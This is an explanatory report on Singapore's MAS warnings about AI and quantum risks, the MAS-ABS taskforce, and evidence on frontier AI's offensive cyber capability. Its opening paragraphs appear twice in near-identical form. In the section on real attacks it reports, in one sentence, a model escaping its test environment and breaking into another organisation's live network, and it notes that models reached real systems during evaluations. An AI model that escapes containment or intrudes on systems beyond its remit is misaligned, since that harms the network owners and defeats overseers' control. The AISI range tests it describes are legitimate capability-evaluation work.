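# Singapore's MAS on AI and quantum risks to financial institutions, and the taskforce it formed

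## What MAS announced in July 2026

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is Singapore's central bank and regulates all of the country's financial institutions, from banks and insurers to financial advisers and dealers in digital payment tokens. On 28 July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), the banks' industry body, announced a taskforce to defend the financial sector against cyber threats driven by artificial intelligence (AI). The same day, at the press conference for MAS's annual report, its managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned that AI and quantum computing were adding to financial institutions' security risks.

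Chia's speech, *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), mostly covers economic growth, inflation, the Singapore dollar, gold trading and MAS's net profit of S$20.0 billion. Near the end, Chia named three security threats. Criminals can use AI to run more convincing scams. Attackers can use frontier AI models, the most capable general models of their time, to break into institutions' systems. In the medium term, quantum computers could break the encryption that protects financial data and communications.

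### The threats and the response to each

The scams that worried Chia begin with phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get a victim's password or money. AI lets criminals do this more persuasively and to many people at once, using messages tailored to each target and deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of a real person). Scam cases and losses in Singapore both fell in 2025, the first such fall since 2021. MAS is keeping banks' existing safeguards against scams, such as a waiting period before higher-risk transactions go through. It will also review how well banks' fraud-detection models work, including how well they use AI. It is running a trial with the police, the government technology agency GovTech and five banks to find out whether models trained on pooled data catch more scam transactions. Chia expected findings in 2027.

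A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do something the software should prevent, such as reading other customers' records. An exploit is a way of using that flaw to attack, often a short program. A patch is a change that removes the flaw. Once people know about a flaw, attackers try to build an exploit while defenders try to write a patch and install it everywhere the software runs. A bank is in danger for as long as an exploit exists and its systems lack the patch.

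Chia said frontier AI affects this race in two ways. Models find more flaws, including in widely used software and in shared technology that many institutions rely on. They also shorten the time between finding a flaw and having a working exploit, from weeks to days or even hours. An institution therefore has more patches to install and less time for each. It can't install every patch on arrival, because a bad change can itself bring down a system. According to *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026), a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners, MAS has observed that poor management of system changes was behind a significant number of IT incidents at financial institutions.

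Chia cited no measurement for the fall from weeks to hours. In April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which oversees the computer systems that essential services such as banking depend on, had given a different figure. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) described the change as "reportedly" from "months to hours". The two authorities agree on the direction, but I would treat neither figure as data.

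## What MAS announced in July 2026

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) is the country's central bank and regulates all its financial institutions, from banks and insurers to financial advisers and dealers in digital payment tokens. On 28 July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS), the banks' industry body, announced a taskforce to defend the financial sector against cyber threats driven by artificial intelligence (AI). At the press conference for the MAS annual report the same day, MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, warned that AI and quantum computing were both adding to financial institutions' security risks.

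Chia's speech, *Remarks on the MAS Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026), mostly covers economic growth, inflation, the Singapore dollar, gold trading and MAS's net profit of S$20.0 billion. Near the end, Chia named three security threats. Criminals can use AI to run more convincing scams. Attackers can use frontier AI models, the most capable general models of their time, to break into institutions' systems. In the medium term, quantum computers could break the encryption that protects financial data and communications.

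### The threats and the response to each

The scams that concerned Chia begin with phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get a victim's password or money. AI lets criminals do this more persuasively and to many people at once, using messages tailored to each target and deepfakes (synthetic audio or video of a real person). Scam cases and losses in Singapore both fell in 2025, for the first time since 2021. MAS is keeping banks' existing safeguards, such as a waiting period before higher-risk transactions go through. It will also review how well banks' fraud-detection models work, including how well they use AI. MAS is running a trial with the police, the government technology agency GovTech and five banks to find out whether models trained on pooled data catch more scam transactions. Chia expected findings in 2027.

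A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do something the software should prevent, such as reading other customers' records. An exploit is a way of using that flaw to attack, often a short program. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. Once people know about a flaw, attackers try to build an exploit while defenders try to write a patch and install it everywhere the software runs. A bank is in danger while an exploit exists and its systems lack the patch.

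Chia said frontier AI models turn up more flaws, including flaws in widely used software and in shared technology that many institutions rely on. He said they also shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and a working exploit, from weeks to days or even hours. An institution therefore has more patches to install and less time for each. But it can't install every patch on arrival, because a bad change can itself bring down a system. MAS has observed that poor management of system changes lay behind a significant number of IT incidents at financial institutions, according to *MAS consults on proposed amendments to notices on technology risk management* (2026), a note by the law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners.

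Chia cited no measurement for the fall from weeks to hours. In April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore (CSA), which oversees the computer systems that essential services such as banking depend on, had described the change differently. Its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026) said the fall was "reportedly" from "months to hours". The two authorities agree on the direction, but their figures are rough descriptions and weak evidence of the size of the change.

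MAS has responded to the cyber threat in increasingly strict steps. In April it advised institutions to patch faster and to use AI in their own defence. On 1 July it introduced a requirement for "key" financial institutions to carry out AI-assisted red teaming on critical internet-facing systems. In red teaming, authorised testers try to break into an institution's systems so that it can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. In AI-assisted red teaming, AI models help look for those weaknesses.

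Chia said the next step, supervisory expectations, would come "soon". These are the standards against which MAS judges an institution. Key institutions would have to assess their defences against AI-enabled attacks and submit plans to strengthen them. Chia wanted the plans to cover finding and patching flaws at scale, testing changes before they go live, and restoring critical systems after a disruption. He did not define "key" institutions or name any, and there appears to be no public list.

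Quantum computing poses a different sort of problem because nobody yet has a quantum computer that can break widely used encryption. Some of that encryption depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any practical time, but that a powerful enough quantum computer could. Chia reported that some experts expect quantum computers to be able to break existing encryption in 5 to 10 years, and that others think it could take less than 5. MAS advised institutions in 2024 on how to prepare. Chia promised supervisory expectations later in 2026, with timelines for institutions to list the encryption they use, decide what to replace first, and build the skills and oversight to replace it.

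MAS wants institutions to reach "quantum resilience before the end of this decade", which means the end of 2030 at the latest, about four and a half years after the speech. If the 5-to-10-year estimate is right, institutions that meet the target would be ready in time, though with only months to spare if the true figure is five years. If the shorter estimates are right, some may be too late.

### The risk of a fall in AI investment

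Earlier in the speech, Chia had also raised an economic risk from AI. Global growth and financial markets have come to depend on very large investment in data centres and chips, and that investment might not last.

By his figures, companies connected with AI account for around 40% of the market value of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, and more than 30% of the MSCI EM Asia Index, which tracks emerging Asian markets. In the United States, they also account for around half of investment-grade bond issuance (bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings), 38% of issuance of riskier high-yield bonds, and 87% of new venture capital. In Asia, AI-driven electronics made up more than 70% of export growth in 2026 up to the speech, compared with 46% in 2024.

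Chia thought the near term fairly secure, since the big cloud companies have committed orders and strong cash flow. Further out, they and the model developers plan to spend more than their cash flow and commercial revenue, so they will need a great deal of outside money. Investors will want revenue growth in return. If it disappoints, the companies will cut their spending and their share prices will fall, while lenders could be exposed to businesses with worsening cash flow and weak loan terms. Credit could then tighten sharply around the world. Chia did not predict this outcome, and he gave equal attention to a long boom with broad productivity gains, which would raise difficult questions for central banks about inflation and interest rates.

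MAS prepares for this risk through ordinary financial supervision, including stress tests, which estimate how institutions, companies and households would cope with a bad scenario. It updated these tests to include a sharp tightening in financial conditions. The results showed that the domestic system was broadly resilient, with small pockets of vulnerability among highly indebted households and companies. This work is separate from the taskforce's work on security. A bank with excellent cyber defences could still lose money on loans to a failing data-centre developer, and the taskforce has no role in preventing such losses.

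### What the headlines ran together

The taskforce deals only with AI. In their joint release, MAS and ABS (2026) named it the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce (ACT), described its purpose entirely in terms of AI-driven threats, and did not mention quantum computing. Chia promised separate supervisory expectations on quantum risk for later in the year. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* (2026), published on the day of the speech, mentioned those expectations in the summary line under its headline. But the headline continued "forms task force to prepare defences", from which a reader would naturally conclude that the taskforce covers both risks.

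The speech probably encouraged the mix-up, because Chia covered quantum computing immediately after the taskforce, under a heading about "AI-enabled threats". Xinhua's *Singapore sets up AI taskforce to bolster financial sector against cyber threats* (2026), a shorter report from the same evening, kept to the joint release and got the scope right.

"Forms" is also slightly misleading, because the taskforce had been bringing its members together since May. They include MAS, ABS, the three big local banks and the operators of the stock exchange and payment systems. ABS had begun coordinating its own members even earlier. Reuters' *Association of Banks in Singapore monitoring potential threats from frontier AI models* (2026) quoted ABS's director on 27 April as saying that ABS was working with banks to monitor threats, share intelligence and coordinate their efforts to reduce the risk. The July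 announcement made this existing work public and gave the group a name, though Chia also called it ABS-ACT.

CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), published on 14 October, uses similar wording but concerns a later task force, separate from the one that MAS and ABS announced in July.

### How the announcement came about

The sequence began in April, when the US company Anthropic started testing an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, with about 50 companies instead of releasing it to the public. Koh's *Cybersecurity alert in S'pore as Claude-maker Anthropic tests new AI model* (2026), in *The Straits Times*, reported Anthropic's claim that the model had found vulnerabilities in every major browser and operating system. CSA published its advisory on 15 April and said it had no indication at the time that anyone was misusing such capabilities.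 Two days later, MAS issued an advisory to all financial institutions. *MAS Advisory on AI-Driven Threats* (2026), by the compliance firm Waystone, attributes MAS's move to Mythos and to OpenAI's release of GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model tuned for defensive security work.

*MAS, bank CEOs convene over AI cyberthreats* (Oh, 2026) described a meeting between MAS and the heads of major financial institutions. The meeting became public on 5 May. That day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that the government had no access to Mythos and knew of no local bank that did. Members had asked whether AI created a new class of systemic financial risk, and Tan said the government saw "an amplification of an existing systemic risk" and not a wholly new category. The same day, CSA wrote to the boards of organisations that run critical infrastructure and urged them to commission a review of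 their cyber defences.

| Date (2026) | Event | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 April | CSA issues an alert | Frontier AI and cyberattacks |
| 15 April | CSA publishes its advisory | Frontier AI and cyberattacks |
| 17 April | MAS sends an advisory to all financial institutions | Frontier AI and cyberattacks |
| 5 May | News emerges that MAS has met financial institutions' chief executives | Frontier AI and cyberattacks |
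| 10 June | MAS opens a consultation on stricter technology-risk notices | Technology risk in general |
| 1 July | MAS introduces the red-teaming requirement for key institutions | Frontier AI and cyberattacks |
| 28 July | Chia gives his speech; MAS and ABS announce the taskforce | Speech: AI and quantum. Taskforce: AI only |
| 7 October | MAS issues guidelines on AI risk management | Institutions' own use of AI |
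| November | MAS consults on quantum-safe migration | Quantum computing |

The AI risk-management guidelines, which apply to all financial institutions from 7 October 2027, concern the AI that institutions use themselves, not defence against criminals who use AI. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists the main expectations: clear accountability for AI risks, management of those risks throughout a system's life, and control over third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) stressed that an institution answers for the AI in its services even when another company built or runs it. The guidelines cover all AI technologies, so they presumably also cover the AI tools that MAS wants institutions to use for finding flaws and spotting fraud.

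### What happens to an institution that ignores MAS

MAS has used several kinds of document in this campaign, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

Notices are the strongest of them because they place legally binding requirements on a whole class of institutions, such as all banks. (A directive does the same for a single institution.) MAS's power to issue notices on technology risk comes from clause 29 of the Parliament of Singapore's *Financial Services and Markets Bill*, which became law in 2022. An institution that fails to comply commits an offence and faces a fine of up to S$1 million, plus up to S$100,000 for each day the offence continues after conviction.

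*Financial Services and Markets Act 2022 Provisions on Technology and Risk Management*, a summary by the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, explains how this works in practice. The power took effect on 10 May 2024, and MAS issued new notices on technology risk and cyber hygiene the same day. Before then, MAS relied on separate laws for each type of institution and could regulate technology only for regulated activities. Now it can also set requirements for any other system whose links to the rest of the institution might spread an attack. MAS can settle a breach out of court by offering composition, in which the institution pays a sum that depends on how serious the breach was.

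Guidelines set out principles or best practice, and an institution that ignores them commits no offence and faces no civil penalties. But according to Baker McKenzie's *Consequences of regulatory breach*, written about cloud outsourcing, MAS may order the institution to take extra measures and may count the failure in its overall risk assessment of that institution. MAS may also contact the institution's regulators in other countries, or make it change an outsourcing arrangement or take the service back in-house. For a large bank that deals with MAS constantly, these consequences may matter more than a fine of S$1 million.

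Circulars, which MAS sends or publishes for information, rank lower still and have no legal effect of their own. Advisories are not a separate class of MAS instrument, and legally they most resemble circulars. An institution does not commit an offence merely by disregarding the 17 April advisory.

A bank that disregards the advice to patch faster could end up breaking a binding rule, whether or not the advice itself is binding. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners, the current technology-risk notices require an institution to keep the unscheduled downtime of each critical system to no more than four hours in any 12 months. If an attacker used an unpatched flaw to knock out a critical system for a day, the bank would exceed that limit.

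The measures in Chia's speech differ in legal force. He called the July red-teaming rule a "requirement" but did not say which instrument contained it, so it is unclear from the speech alone whether an institution that skips the exercise commits an offence. The quantum timelines have less legal force than their name suggests. MAS's *Consultation Paper on Quantum-Safe Migration Guidance and Timelines for the Financial Sector* (2026) proposes to put them in a circular, so MAS would enforce them mainly through its judgement of each institution.

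Some of what Chia asked for on both AI and quantum risk may still become law through changes to MAS's binding notices. In a consultation that opened on 10 June and closed on 31 July 2026, MAS proposed requiring institutions to keep an inventory of all their IT assets, including cryptographic assets. Institutions would also have to test every change to a critical system before it goes live and keep a backup of crucial data that is either offline or impossible to alter. MAS proposed that the rules take effect 12 months after it publishes the final text, which means August 2027 at the earliest.

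## How far frontier AI has changed the cyber threat to banks

In July Chia claimed that frontier AI finds more software flaws and cuts the time to a working exploit from weeks to days or even hours. There is strong evidence for the growing number of flaws, but the evidence on speed is mixed. In tests, the best models can carry out whole attacks within hours. However, records of real attacks show that the time to a working exploit began falling years before these models existed, and many flaws still go unexploited for months.

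### The model that set off the alarm

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. It attributed the model's hacking ability to its general skill at writing and reasoning about code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of the restricted release, such models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company did not release the model to the public because it did not yet have safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. Instead, it gave access to partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the US bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws before attackers got a model of similar ability.

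Anthropic's examples help explain why regulators reacted within days. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for unusually good security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. In FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The maintainers have since patched both. Because these flaws survived years of expert attention, a bank can't assume that other well-known software it runs is free of similar ones.

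Singapore's lack of access to the model was a smaller disadvantage than it looked. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information told Parliament on 5 May that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already had comparable cyber skills and was more widely available, and that open-source models would probably catch up within months (MDDI, 2026). In October, Anthropic also opened an expanded access programme that lets security teams apply to use its most capable models, including a successor called Claude Mythos 5.1, so a Singapore bank presumably no longer needs Anthropic to pick it as a partner.

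### How many flaws the models find

The first results came on 22 May, in an update also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Around 50 partners had together found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in their software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. That was over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's next-best model.

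Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Anyone may read and reuse open-source code, and banks' systems contain a good deal of it, often inside products they buy from other companies. The scan produced 23,019 suspected flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real and 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical. If the same rate holds for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 are high or critical.

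Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the people who maintain the software, and they had patched 75. The reporting had only begun recently, which explains part of the gap, but some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because they couldn't design patches fast enough.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), a researcher at the vulnerability-data company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public ledger in September. Anthropic by then counted 26,153 findings, but only 2,736 had reached the ledger, which listed 202 as fixed and 245 as withdrawn. Anthropic's own dashboard listed 421 as patched, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. Of the findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.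 Taken with the May figures, this suggests cutting any headline count of "severe" AI-found flaws by roughly two-fifths.

Garrity also doubted Anthropic's claim that over 91% of its checked findings were real, because the ledger showed more withdrawals than fixes. That inference is weaker because maintainers can reject a bad report quickly, while a valid one may wait weeks for a patch. There was no confirmed fix yet for 2,096 reported findings.

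Mythos Preview scored 83.1% in Anthropic's tests on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reported. But the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called it "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has good reason to withhold some of them, because publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers, and the industry customarily waits 90 days. Even so, by July more than 150 findings had passed Anthropic's own deadline without appearing in the ledger.

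*State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), which does not depend on Anthropic, found that newly published vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of 2026 from the previous six months. Its figures imply a total of around 35,000, about 11,000 more than in the previous half-year. Only 1,061 vulnerabilities in the data are credited to AI-assisted discovery, so these account for at most about a tenth of the rise. Many finders probably use AI without mentioning it, but the data can't show how many.

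The rise extends to software that almost everyone uses. In November Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. He also said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and he credited AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Chia's first claim therefore holds, though AI's exact share of the increase is unknown.

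### What the models can do in tests

After finding a flaw, an intruder usually still has to move between machines, collect passwords and gain wider permissions before reaching anything valuable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well advanced models can do this on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model has to break through without human help.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the April test, which began with puzzles that each tested a single skill. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The second part was The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Its performance was still improving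 when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), so an attacker who could pay for more tokens could expect to do better.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos Preview. On a set of expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in a later round of testing, Mythos Preview scored higher on The Last Ones than it had before. It also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system that it had failed to solve in April.

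The hardest range so far is Zero Energy, which AISI designed with the NCSC. It imitates the network of a firm that holds sensitive research, and it follows many recommended security practices. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no deliberately planted route for the attacker, so a model had to find a weakness that the range's designers didn't know about. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every run they completed.

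| Range | Model | Full solves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones (weakly defended company network) | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, later test | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (industrial control system) | Mythos Preview, April | None |
| | GPT-5.5 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, later test | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy (better-defended company network) | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
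| | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median solve cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The fastest run, which is the "five hours" in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had spent five months building the range, and the models beat it the first time it was used.

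A large bank is a harder target than Zero Energy. The range had no security team to detect or respond to intruders, so the test can't show whether a model would escape detection. The range was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though they had no login details. The NCSC warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But it thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could break into some UK company networks, especially those that fall short of its basic security standards. That risk may apply more to a bank's smaller suppliers than to the bank itself.

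AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse to help with attacks, so an ordinary OpenAI customer would get much less help with attacks. But anyone can download open-weight models, run them privately and remove the safeguards. In 2025 AISI found that such models trailed the best closed ones on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. KBY Technologies puts the current gap at 4 to 6 months, and the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable cyber capability during 2027.

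AISI has also raised its estimate of how quickly AI models' cyber capabilities are improving. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reported that in February 2026 AISI calculated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every 8 months. At the newer rate, task length would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than less than threefold.

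MDDI told Parliament in May that Mythos was part of a continuum and not a step change, while in December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The ministry was right that no single model stood apart for long. But when capabilities improve this quickly, seven months of steady progress can make a risk assessment as outdated as a sudden jump would. The NCSC now regards any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

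### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Chia's second claim is about the time between discovering a flaw and having a working exploit. The AISI results don't measure this directly, because they time a whole attack. The long-running records of real attacks measure from some point other than the flaw's discovery.

Mandiant, Google's security business, measures the time between the release of a patch and attackers' first use of the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means that attackers, on average, started before a patch was available. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the source of the 2025 estimate, describes such early attacks as routine. The fall in this measure came before Mythos Preview existed, so the frontier models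 of 2026 can't have caused it.

The Mandiant figures also show a limit to the advice to patch faster. When attackers exploit a flaw before a patch exists, a bank has to rely on its other defences, such as keeping systems off the internet, separating parts of its network and detecting intruders early.

VulnCheck measures the time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation. Garrity found that the median for exploited flaws fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. That supports the claim that attacks are getting faster, but two of his other figures don't. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. Attackers exploited about 200 flaws within 31 days of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025.

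An average of −7 days and a median of 80 are compatible because they describe different sets of attacks. A few flaws that attackers used long before the patch can also pull an average down without moving the median much. Together, the records show that the time to exploitation varies very widely. For every 100 vulnerabilities published in the half-year, VulnCheck added only 1.4 to its list of exploited ones. Attackers were using nearly a quarter of those on the list by the day of publication, while half took 80 days or more to be exploited. Planning for exploitation within hours is therefore sensible for a bank's most exposed systems, but the typical flaw is not exploited that quickly.

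### Attacks outside the laboratory

In its May answer to Parliament, MDDI said it had not yet seen fully autonomous AI agents run an attack campaign from start to finish, but thought this was only a matter of time. Some cases have come close, and *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) lists several. In autumn 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely. In July 2026, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen is a consultancy that argues for faster American investment in this field, so its claim that a "critical threshold" has been crossed deserves some caution.

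In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed login details, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

Criminals' use of AI then became visible. On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers were using software that security professionals had written for authorised testing, and running it with cheap open models or with access bought from illicit resellers. One such tool, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

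The NCSC stressed that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The tools search faster and more thoroughly than people do and cost little to run, so a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years can turn up in minutes. They are also noisy, so for now they are fairly easy to detect. The agency judged that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. This fits its earlier forecast that AI tools would increase attacks on unpatched systems by 2027.

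Three weeks before that report, Martin noted in an account of the NCSC's annual review that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the surge in newly found vulnerabilities. Both observations can be true, because AI-assisted attacks can multiply without using new flaws if attackers are mostly looking for old mistakes. Data from the security company Rapid7 also show that disclosures of serious vulnerabilities grew much faster than confirmed exploitation between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. So the first danger to materialise differs from the one Chia emphasised in July. In the short run, knowing about every internet-facing system and stray password may matter as much to a bank as keeping up with new patches.

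The NCSC's statement, as Martin reported it, referred to incidents in "multiple sectors" but did not count them or separate out banks. Banks should be less exposed than most, since regulators require them to do much of what the agency calls good practice, but they are still targets. Anthropic reported in May that Mythos Preview had helped a bank in its programme detect and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. A criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to push the transfer through. This was a scam rather than a break-in at the bank, and it shows that the same technology can help defenders.

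### How one flaw can reach a whole sector

Banks buy many of their systems from the same suppliers and build on the same open-source code, which makes simultaneous break-ins more likely even if each bank's own risk stays the same. Suppose ten banks each have a 1% chance of a serious break-in in a given month. If their weaknesses are unrelated, the chance that three or more suffer one in the same month is roughly 1 in 9,000. If instead all ten run the same product and the 1% comes entirely from flaws in it, the average number of break-ins is the same, but the chance that all ten suffer one at once is 1 in 100.

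Simultaneous failures do more damage than the same number spread over several years. If one bank's systems fail, its customers can use an account elsewhere and other banks can keep payments moving. Those alternatives disappear when many banks' systems fail together, and the specialists who repair them have too many clients at once.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit for it. The exploit would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site could have looked legitimate to a customer. Even a bank with excellent security could have done little to prevent this, because the weakness lay in other people's devices. The flaw now has a patch.

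Shared software carried this risk long before AI, but the labour needed for each attack limited the damage. Even with a flaw that worked everywhere, attackers had to study each victim's network separately, and skilled people could handle only a few at a time. If a model can do that work for a few hundred dollars, a gang can attack many banks in a short period, before they have all installed the patch. This is a good reason to accept MDDI's view that AI amplifies an existing systemic risk rather than creating a new kind. That view also implies that Singapore can strengthen its existing rules on technology and suppliers instead of inventing a separate regime.

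Sharing software also has an advantage, because one patch from the maintainers of a common component can protect every institution that installs it. Anthropic chose its first partners partly for this reason, since their systems make up a very large part of what attackers worldwide can target.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September that AI would help attackers more than defenders for the time being. Attackers can already use AI freely, whereas ideas for autonomous defence are not yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes are also more harmful for defenders, because a bank's agent that wrongly shuts down a payment system causes the disruption it was meant to prevent, while an attacker's agent that fails can keep trying.

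The figures on repairs support Chismon. Models find flaws far faster than people fix them, and attackers can exploit known flaws until they are patched. Anthropic described this as a risky interim period, but it expects defenders to come out ahead eventually because developers will be able to catch flaws before they release software.

Garrity is also more optimistic about the present. He argued that giving defenders access to frontier models is more likely to help them than to help attackers, and that the evidence so far shows a "real but modest" impact. His main evidence is that attackers had exploited only 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all vulnerabilities. They had exploited one of the 126 published vulnerabilities that he traced to Anthropic's scan.

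The low rate of exploitation among flaws credited to AI shows that responsible disclosure works reasonably well, but it doesn't measure how many flaws attackers find with AI. Nearly all the people who credit AI for a discovery are defenders, who report the flaw and usually wait for a patch before publishing it. An attacker who finds a flaw with AI tells nobody, and if the flaw comes to light later, it will probably be recorded as an ordinary exploited vulnerability.

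The writer Drew Breunig noticed that Mythos Preview did better in AISI's April tests when it could use more tokens. He concluded that securing a system requires spending more on discovering exploits than attackers will spend on exploiting them (quoted in Willison, 2026). On that view, large banks should do well because they can outspend most criminals, and small institutions should worry. But the argument leaves out what happens after discovery. A bank that pays for an exhaustive search and then takes two months to install the patches is little safer. The argument also understates the benefits of sharing, because many defenders can split the cost of searching a common component.

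A bank's control over its repair work may matter more than its budget. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a scanning tool for companies, customers used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributed the speed to these companies fixing their own code, without having to wait for volunteers. A bank can do the same with software it writes, but it depends on the supplier to fix software it buys.

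Better evidence should arrive during 2027. Attackers often take months or years to exploit a published flaw, so the most informative figure will be how many of the vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 they have used by then. If that number has risen as much as publications, which rose 45%, the lull that Garrity measured was only a delay. If successive models search the same software and find fewer serious flaws each time, the supply of flaws is running out and defenders are making progress. This hasn't happened yet with Firefox, where the stronger model found many more flaws than its predecessor.

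The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests against active defenders. AISI said in April that it intended to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but Zero Energy still had no defenders. If models succeed against a competent security team, or learn to avoid detection, the NCSC's reassurance that current attacks are easy to detect will no longer apply. Once equally capable open-weight models arrive, real attacks would test this on banks and suppliers that have had different amounts of time to prepare.

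## The taskforce and what it can do

According to Chia, the taskforce that MAS and ABS announced in July brings MAS together with senior technology and cyber leaders from major financial institutions. It is mainly a way for them to share what they learn about attacks and defences, try out new tools together and write advice based on the results. Singapore's banks run much of the same software, so what one bank learns is often useful to the rest. The taskforce has no stated power to make anyone follow its advice.

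### The members and what depends on them

MAS and ABS named eight members, counting themselves.

| Member | What it runs | What a failure would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MAS | Supervision of the whole sector, and the system through which banks settle large payments with each other | Large payments between banks would stall |
| ABS | No bank or payment system; it represents and coordinates banks | Payments would continue, but banks would lose a channel for coordinating in a crisis |
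| DBS, OCBC and UOB | The three big local banks | Households and businesses could lose access to their money |
| Singapore Exchange (SGX) | The stock and derivatives markets, and the clearing and settlement of trades | Investors couldn't trade, and trades already agreed might not settle |
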